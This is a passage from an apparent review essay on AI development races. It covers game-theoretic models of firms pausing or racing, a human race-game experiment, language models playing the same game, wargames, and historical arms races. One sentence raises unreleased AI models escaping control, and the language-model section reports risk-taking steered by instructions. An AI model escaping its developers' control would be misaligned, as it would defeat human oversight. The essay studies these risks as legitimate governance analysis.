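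Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches the opposite conclusion. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, much as a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing alone is dangerous enough. Tan argues that the results differ because their model covers the decision to start a race, while the rivals in Tan's model are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. This describes the two models reasonably well but doesn't settle which one fits AGI. Developers in the middle of a race can still respond to each other. Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster during the race would not slow it, since winning would be worth as much as before. That follows if the rival will deploy regardless, but a disaster that frightened both sides might change what each expects the other to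 do.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm's decision can depend on what the other has done. Two firms develop their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

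Developing a little further raises all of a firm's future profits by some proportion, but it also puts all of them at risk. The firm should continue until the proportional gain from further progress equals the chance of disaster. For example, if another month of progress would permanently raise profits by 2 per cent, the firm should go on if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and stop if it is 3 per cent.

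That gain depends on where the rival is, which gives two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced from the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it could be sure the rival would not advance further. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier ends up between these limits in every equilibrium.

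To see why neither firm goes past the upper limit, suppose both have reached it and A stops. B sees this immediately and has its best chance to pull ahead, but the hazard still outweighs the gain, so B stops too. A can predict that B won't take advantage of its restraint, so A has no reason to continue. In Tan's model, a cautious side has no such assurance, because its rival deploys regardless of what that side does.

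The shared danger eventually ends this race, but perhaps very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a prize that grows at 30 per cent for each year of progress, while the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at 40 per cent. If they always split the prize evenly, both stop after about a year, by which time the total risk of disaster is 22 per cent. If the split depends on who is ahead, so that a firm with a one-year lead gets 73 per cent of the prize, the frontier stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 years. The total risk is then between 44 and 78 per cent, and in at least one equilibrium the firms reach the upper limit. Most people would find such a risk intolerable, but these firms take it even though they are rational, fully informed and afraid of ruin.

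### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A firm might not find out right away that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it keeps advancing, which reduces its rival's profits and keeps both firms in danger.

This example uses invented numbers, which also apply to the next model. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of α = 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of β = 0.3. Firms discount future profits at *r* = 0.25 a year. As long as anyone is developing, the hazard rate is a constant 0.6 a year, which means a 45 per cent chance of disaster within any one year. At that level of danger, both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop.

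Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 4 to each firm and racing until disaster strikes is worth 1.5. Stopping alone is worth only 0.9 if the rival never notices. A firm will therefore stop first only if it expects the rival to find out soon enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the longest average delay that still makes this worthwhile is

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α)

where λ is the hazard. Here that is 3.2 years. If the delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop. At a hazard of 100 per cent a year the limit is 6.4 years, so firms can put up with slower news when the technology is more dangerous.

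Even with faster news, each firm would still like the other to stop first, because whoever stops second gains a little ground. This creates a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. When news travels fast enough, the wait is short, and the expected distance by which the firms overshoot the upper limit shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might never stop, whatever it sees. They call such a firm "crazy", though a firm that denies there is any danger would look the same from outside. The outcome now depends on how confident each firm is that the other is rational. With the numbers above, the paper's formulas give these ranges.

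| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Racing to disaster is the only equilibrium | Both racing and stopping together are equilibria | Rational firms will probably or possibly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | below 53% confidence | 53–95% | above 95% |
| 2 years | below 59% | 59–71% | above 71% |
| 1 year | below 46% | no such range | above 46% |

With low trust, a firm that stops will probably be the only one to stop, so neither does. With intermediate trust, the firms can stop if both expect to do so on the same date, but neither will go first. With high trust, stopping first becomes attractive, and the upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls quickly as trust grows. If news takes a year on average, the bound is 48 per cent at 55 per cent confidence and under 5 per cent at 80 per cent.

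In the table, faster news can also make things worse. Two firms that are each 55 per cent confident in the other can agree to stop together if news takes three years on average to reach them. At two years they can't, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At one year they again have some chance of stopping. This is because the firms can stop in two ways. If one stops first, it wants its rival to find out soon, so faster news helps. But if both have agreed on a date, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and faster news strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore undermine an informal understanding without being good enough to replace it.

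### Keeping pace with safety research

Irreversible stopping is a strong assumption. AI companies can pause for a month and then resume, and safety researchers can use that month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for both. Each firm's speed can be anything from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the level of AI that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

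Start with two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and let the hazard above it be a constant λ. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year and they face no risk. The value of this, in years of current profit, is

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like an additional discount rate. The value is

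1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If α stays at 0.5, β at 0.3 and *r* at 0.25, and safety advances at *g* = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent a year. At that hazard, both options are worth about 5.9 years of profit.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer together. For an equilibrium, we also have to ask whether one firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which firms respond only to their current positions, and they find three cases:

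- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 12 per cent, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, here 30 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

When the hazard changes with the distance above the threshold, the same conditions apply to an average that the paper calls the effective hazard.

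The 12 per cent cut-off also applies to whether pacing is an equilibrium, because firms can respond at once. If A speeds up, B does too, so A gains no lead. A will therefore speed up only if it prefers a joint race to joint pacing.

The upper cut-off is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses more. When both slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up some growth but suffers less damage from its rival's progress, so its net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only the leader slows, it loses (1 − *g*)α and the rival keeps gaining on it. Avoiding the hazard for a while justifies this loss only if the hazard is above 30 per cent.

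Between the two cut-offs the firms are in a stag hunt, so each will keep to a safe pace only if it trusts its rivals to do the same. At a hazard of 20 per cent, pacing together is worth 5.9 years of profit, while racing together is worth only 4 and carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster within five years. Fear of disaster is then enough to sustain an agreement but not to create one. Faster safety research helps with both. Raising *g* from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the cut-offs to 6 and 15 per cent, because the firms then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace.

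Pacing is also harder to begin when the firms are already well above the threshold, because they have to pause while safety catches up, losing growth and remaining in danger the whole time. With a 20 per cent hazard and the numbers above, two firms that are level will pause only if safety can catch up within about nineteen months. If one firm is ahead, it has to slow down and let the other catch up to get a safe outcome.

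A pause is worthwhile because of the prospect of catching up. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that is permanently dangerous once built. A firm then stops only if going further would raise the hazard quickly enough, because stopping doesn't remove the existing hazard. A severe but steady danger gives it no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, since firms that will probably be ruined anyway have less to protect. The effect of danger on rivals therefore depends on whether restraint would make them safer, which was also the weak point of Tan's argument.

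### Models kept inside the company

Firms can respond at once only if they know what their rivals are doing, and unreleased models make that difficult. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and creates no danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if both firms race afterward.

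Pacing survives if that lead isn't worth the added risk of disaster. With the same numbers, pacing can survive a lag of up to about four months at a hazard of 13 per cent, one year at 15 per cent and 2.9 years at 20 per cent. Below 12 per cent no lag is short enough, and above 30 per cent pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

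Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. But they assume that only deployed models are dangerous. If an unreleased model could escape control, the lag would hide that growing danger as well as the firm's lead.

### Why the same information can help or harm

These results seem to conflict with the 2013 model, where teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. Part of the conflict disappears once winning is less certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model, with two states as the competitors, but let luck affect the result. If *k* is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, state 1 wins with probability

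e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* = 1 and a 99 per cent chance if *m* = 50.

As in the 2013 model, publishing capabilities leads rivals who are far apart to take fewer risks and close rivals to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is high, because a small sacrifice of safety then gains the most in a close race. They expect *m* to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. By that standard, public information would be more dangerous than private if AGI were built by enlarging today's systems, but not if it needed an unforeseen breakthrough.

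The rest of the conflict comes from timing. In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Learning that a rival is close can make a shortcut more or less tempting, but neither side can use the information to reward restraint or respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep watching each other and can react, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. A single leaderboard score might tempt a developer to take a shortcut if it is about to make an irrevocable choice. If the developer still has time to respond, a series of scores, or proof that a rival has stopped a training run, can reassure it.

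If so, transparency should help most while the trailing side can still catch up, and it could become dangerous near the end of a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while neither can deploy AGI, but a side that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He suggests combining monitoring with a windfall clause, because the sides would rush at the end only if the winner took nearly everything.

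### Several rivals, different fears and everyone else

All of these models have two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh argue that if everyone sees every stop at once, their upper limit holds for any number of firms. The last firm still going would stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. If there are delays in seeing stops and doubts about rivals, having more firms probably makes restraint harder, though Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse this case. A developer that is 90 per cent confident in each of five rivals is only 59 per cent confident in all five (if their behaviour is independent), and the danger remains if even one firm never stops.

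The two-firm models also assume that the rivals are equal or differ only in how far they have progressed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a state that lags behind its rival. If the two are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, it refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a wider gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

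Whether rivals slow down may also depend on whose technology is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the leading firm. They conjecture that if a second firm close behind also added to the danger, one firm's stopping could encourage its rival to continue, because continuing would then be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's choices affect safety, whatever the two sides know about each other, because each side relies partly on the other's precautions and invests less in its own.

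A more serious omission is that the model leaves out disagreement about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that every firm knows the hazard rate, but nobody knows it for AGI. In the pacing example, a firm that puts the hazard at 20 per cent would like to pace, but a rival that puts it at 5 per cent would rather race and can force a race by speeding up. The less worried firm decides the outcome, even if it is wrong about the hazard. Better evidence about the danger might therefore restrain firms more than better monitoring would, provided that it convinced the least worried firm.

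Even firms that agreed about the hazard would count only their own losses. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account. Tan compares the rivals in his model with a planner who counts both competitors' losses from a catastrophe, but not the rest of society's.

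As a rough extension of the pacing example, suppose a disaster also costs outsiders 1,000 times one firm's current annual profit. If we discount that loss at the same 25 per cent and ignore what customers gain from faster progress, pacing becomes better than racing for the firms and outsiders combined at a hazard of about 0.6 per cent a year. The firms themselves don't want to pace until the hazard reaches 12 per cent. Between those figures, two firms would still choose to race even if they trusted each other completely and could see everything the other did.

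## How people and language models behave in race games

The models so far assume that developers work out their best strategy and follow it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers were paid to play a short race online. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) registered two predictions. They expected players to be more careful when recklessness carried a maximum risk of 90 per cent than when it carried 60 per cent, and they expected a player's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how recklessly that player raced. Neither prediction held. The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, came from later exploratory analyses.

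### The experiment

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds and ended with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The average length was about nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

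Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned more points in every round, but a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

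Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Two players therefore did much better by both choosing Safe at the two higher risk levels, yet players at both levels chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. These rates of Unsafe choices and the main analysis cover 2,888 decisions by 172 pairs, from the second round on.

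The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Many players had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival, and a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. The new group played Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, and the difference just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). But the researchers ran each risk level on different dates, and the groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at the 10 per cent level and 23 per cent at the 60 per cent level. Regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk show no significant difference between the levels.

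### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest exploratory finding is that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002) for a player who had just played Safe and was level with the rival. This would raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

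The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (*p* = 0.048). Being a full step behind would raise the chance of playing Unsafe from 50 to 57 per cent, and one Unsafe move gains only half a step. If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the *p*-value rises to 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move, the coefficient becomes positive (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170), so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

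The rules could explain some of the recklessness of trailing players. A player who stayed behind could not suffer a setback, so Unsafe moves carried no risk unless they led to a win or a tie. A real developer in second place, however, might cause a disaster without ever catching up.

Exploratory results deserve less weight than successful predictions because researchers who have already seen the data can choose among many comparisons. If someone makes twenty independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have a *p*-value below 0.05. Luck could easily explain the result on falling behind, but it is a less likely explanation for the copying, which also agrees with experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where people often repeat the other player's last move.

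Even the finding that players copy a rival's Unsafe move depends on the choice of regression. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type that gives each pair its own baseline, and it reduces the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). The player's own previous move, which made no clear difference in the other regression, has the largest effect in this one. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

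A more basic limitation is that the experiment had no comparison group developing the same technology without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone more reckless.

### The evolutionary model behind the game

The game comes from a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Teams in this model do not calculate their best strategy. They race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. A team earning *f*₁ adopts the strategy of a team earning *f*₂ with probability

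1/(1 + e^(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁)))

where β measures how strongly earnings affect copying. Some teams always work safely and others never do. A third kind, called conditionally safe, starts with Safe and then repeats its rival's last move. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, but a team that never takes precautions loses everything with probability *p*.

Suppose the final prize is much larger than anything teams earn along the way. Measure earnings per unit of time, so that two safe teams get ½ each. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. Safety is therefore better for both if

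*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter, because a team may meet either kind of rival. A safe team earns ½ against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns (1 − *p*)*s* against a safe team and (1 − *p*)*s*/2 against another unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safety earns more when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

At the speed used in the experiment, *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, recklessness spreads and the teams earn more because of it. Above 78 per cent, caution spreads and earns teams more. Between the two, every team would earn more if all were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a single reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

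When the prize is far off, the earnings along the way matter more and caution usually spreads. It can spread even where the teams would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that strict regulation could then do harm. But they measure welfare by the teams' own average earnings, which leaves out the harm that recklessness does to outsiders. They also consider disasters that wipe out a careful rival's earnings. When the prize is near, this leaves both thresholds unchanged because a careful team that has lost the race has little left to lose, which would not be true if the disaster killed people.

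In their newer model, Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy, which plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe move gives a half-step lead that wins the whole prize. Over nine rounds, that single move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

If teams nearly always copy whoever earns more, the four-strategy model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at the 10 and 60 per cent levels and almost none at 90 per cent. People did not play this way, and to match their behaviour the researchers had to make copying very noisy. At the best-fitting value of β, 0.01, a team copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The fit therefore depends largely on the assumption that people respond weakly to what they earn. The researchers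 also chose the four strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models each play the two-player race against copies of itself. Both researchers behind the original experiment worked on this study, so it extends their work rather than independently checking it.

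| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to people's, but the averages hide large differences in how the players behaved. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, both of which began with a round in which both players chose Safe.

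Some models responded to the size of the risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 100 per cent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 per cent at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 per cent throughout. Among people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model with a similar profile.

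Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using one of six descriptions that ranged from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the least raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer ever delegated such decisions to a language model, whoever wrote its instructions could largely determine how much risk it took.

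Races with three, four and five players used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, with no steady trend in either. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races can't show whether adding rivals makes a race more dangerous, a question on which the formal models' results differ.

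It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly in only one model, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the table may be better at this, but they didn't take the same test. A model that avoids an option labelled "Unsafe" might be weighing the risk or just reacting to the word.

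### Wargames with companies and states

Players in these experiments could only choose between two moves. Players have far more freedom in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort and commits to two policy actions it has invented, without knowing the others' plans. A facilitator then decides what happens.

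A typical game had 8 to 12 players. They came from think tanks, university courses, student groups and, in four games, AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and such professionals were the majority in at least ten games. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members already worry about AI risk.

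The companies generally raced, and they often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. They usually sided with their home country, and espionage was widespread. Governments usually had to impose agreements to slow down, and deception was common even then. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

In many races, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. The formal models leave out this possibility. If a state would rather attack than lose, a large lead may be less safe than it is in those models.

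All of this evidence depends heavily on three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. The twelve recurring patterns they list come from their recollections, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. During play, they decided whether a company could be nationalised and how safe an advanced system was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions pushed the stories in particular directions.

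The rules also favour a race. They give the teams victory conditions and a sequence of technologies to develop, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that races broke out. The military attacks and the companies' double talk about safety are more informative because no rule required them, although players may have acted out familiar stories about AI races. The analysis also leaves out games from 2023 onwards that gave players a new set of governance policies to develop, which might have made cooperation easier.

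### How far real developers resemble the players

In the online experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players therefore had more reason to hold back than AI developers, who would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. But they had less reason to seek agreements, because the worst a reckless rival could do was beat them. The rules also gave them no way to make agreements.

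The stakes were small too. A sole winner had between £2 and £2.50 to lose, and some people will gamble that much for fun. A company's directors might be more careful with billions of dollars and many lives at risk, though the prize is also far larger. Safety staff and lawyers can object to a risky release, while investors may press for it. We can't learn which influence is stronger from an experiment on individuals, or from the wargames, which have teams but no controlled comparisons.

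Copying is the behaviour most likely to carry over to AI companies, because people do it in many other games and it doesn't depend on the size of the prize. It could help safety as well as harm it. Players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models similar responses keep firms at a safe pace. The experiment made copying easy by labelling each move and showing it to the rival straight after the round. AI companies can see when a competitor releases a model, but they usually can't see the tests it ran or the release it delayed, so they may copy its speed more readily than its caution.

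## What military technology races show

Players in the online race experiment had about £2 to lose, whereas states have raced for weapons when they believed their survival was at stake. State archives now show what each side feared and what its rival actually had. In four of the best-known races, at least one side badly misjudged the other.

### Why rivals keep arming

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known model describes two states that arm in response to each other. If their armaments are *x* and *y*, then

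d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − α*x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − β*y* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the first state's armaments grow. *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's armaments, and α measures how much the cost of its own armaments slows this growth. *g* is the state's grievance against its rival, and is negative if the state is content. For the second state, *l*, β and *h* correspond to *k*, α and *g*.

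Both sides stop arming when the two speeds are zero, which happens at

*x* = (β*g* + *kh*)/(αβ − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + α*h*)/(αβ − *kl*)

The states settle at these levels if αβ is greater than *kl*, which roughly means that cost restrains them more than fear drives them. If αβ is smaller than *kl*, the balance is unstable and armaments can grow without limit.

Suppose α and β are both 1 and each state has a grievance of 10. If each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.5, both settle at 20 units of armaments. With a reaction strength of 0.9, they settle at 100 units. With a strength of 1.2, there is no stable level, and two states that start at 20 units reach about 140 after five years and 467 after ten.

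An arms race doesn't require grievances. If both states are content (*g* and *h* are −10) but still react with a strength of 1.2, they disarm when both start at the same level below 50 and race when both start at the same level above it. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness, according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a lecture from Florida State University. He also tried a version in which each state responds only to the gap between its rival's armaments and its own. In that version armaments never grow without limit, so he concluded that the wish to match a rival could not explain arms races by itself.

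A third state makes a race more likely. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three states can race even if every pair of them would be stable alone. For example, if each state reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6 and has a restraint of 1, the total pull on it is 0.6 with one rival but 1.2 with two, which exceeds the restraint.

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose almost linearly with the total, by about £0.73 million for each extra £1 million of spending. The fit is impressive, but it is based on only four points. As Smith points out, the same pattern could come from pressures inside each country, such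 as an arms industry, without either side reacting to the other. Most surveys of later research find little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan looked like a better example, but the pattern seems to have broken down after about 1997, around the time both went nuclear.

Richardson's equations suit a build-up better than a race to one invention because armaments in them rise and fall by degrees. They include no finish line, no prize for arriving first and no decision about how much risk to take. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the models contain no choices at all. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They might describe rival AI companies' spending on chips, but they can't explain why a company would skip a safety test to finish first.

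The other mechanism does involve choices. Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* how a state that tries to make itself safer often makes others less safe. A neighbour sees new tanks, can't be sure they are only for defence, and buys its own. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, this is how states with compatible goals can still end up competing and even going to war.

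Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to show when the security dilemma is milder. States cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm, when exploiting others gains them little, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also easier when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Neighbouring states worry less about a fortress than about a tank division, for example, because a fortress can't be used to invade them.

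### Battleships, 1906–1914

British naval policy included something close to a reaction term. As Smith notes, Britain aimed before the First World War to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first of a class that, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*, was meant to make all enemy ships obsolete. *Dreadnought* also devalued Britain's own older battleships, which made up much of its lead, so Germany could now compete in a class of ship that Britain had only just started building.

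In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its warship building. They had been arguing over whether to order four new dreadnoughts or six, but they ended up ordering eight, and the extra German ships they had feared never appeared.

Germany never came close to matching Britain in the naval race before the First World War. By the start of the war, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. Clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost immediately that Britain would win, but German naval leaders were still struggling to admit it in 1914. Talks on limiting the fleets failed in 1912 because neither side would accept an agreement that left it worse off.

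The race slowed because Germany also had to face France and Russia on land, and from 1912 it put more of its money into the army. In Richardson's terms, the cost of armaments finally outweighed Germany's reaction to Britain's buildup. By then the race had already damaged relations. 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014) concludes that British fears of the German fleet and German fears of Russian armaments contributed heavily to the outbreak and spread of the war.

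The British navy sacrificed safety for faster firing, although building battleships did not require anyone to give up a moral limit. Its gunners practised firing as fast as possible, and to save time some crews kept explosive charges outside the armoured magazines and left the magazine doors open. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, killing about 3,300 men, and many historians put at least part of the blame on these habits. Peacetime exercises had rewarded crews for firing quickly without revealing how dangerous the shortcuts would be in battle.

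A smaller naval race nearby came closer to causing a war directly. After losing at sea to Greece in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire set out to acquire two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships were due to arrive first. According to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, the Greek prime minister and a senior staff officer began seriously exploring a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. They never launched it, because the First World War began and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. In the wargames run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the losing side often attacked for the same reason.

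### The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The atomic bomb is the closest of the four cases to an innovation race, because its builders wanted a single invention and believed that whoever got it first might win the war. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Many of the physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb were refugees from Hitler, and they had good reason to fear that Germany was ahead.

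In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the physicists went on with a much smaller effort to build a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. An American reactor did so in December 1942, and the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The United States had therefore been racing for at least two years against a rival that was doing little to build one.

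The project's best-known safety decision concerned the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion released it, so any reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues later did a fuller analysis and reached the same conclusion, even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. In their report, dated 1946, a year after the first test, they still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

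Despite the pressure of the race, the Manhattan Project's physicists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But the check took only a few people and little time, and the answer allowed the project to continue. A handful of people decided in secret how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone else, and nobody knows what they would have done if Hans Bethe had found a small but real danger. Arthur Compton, one of the project's directors, later said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability.

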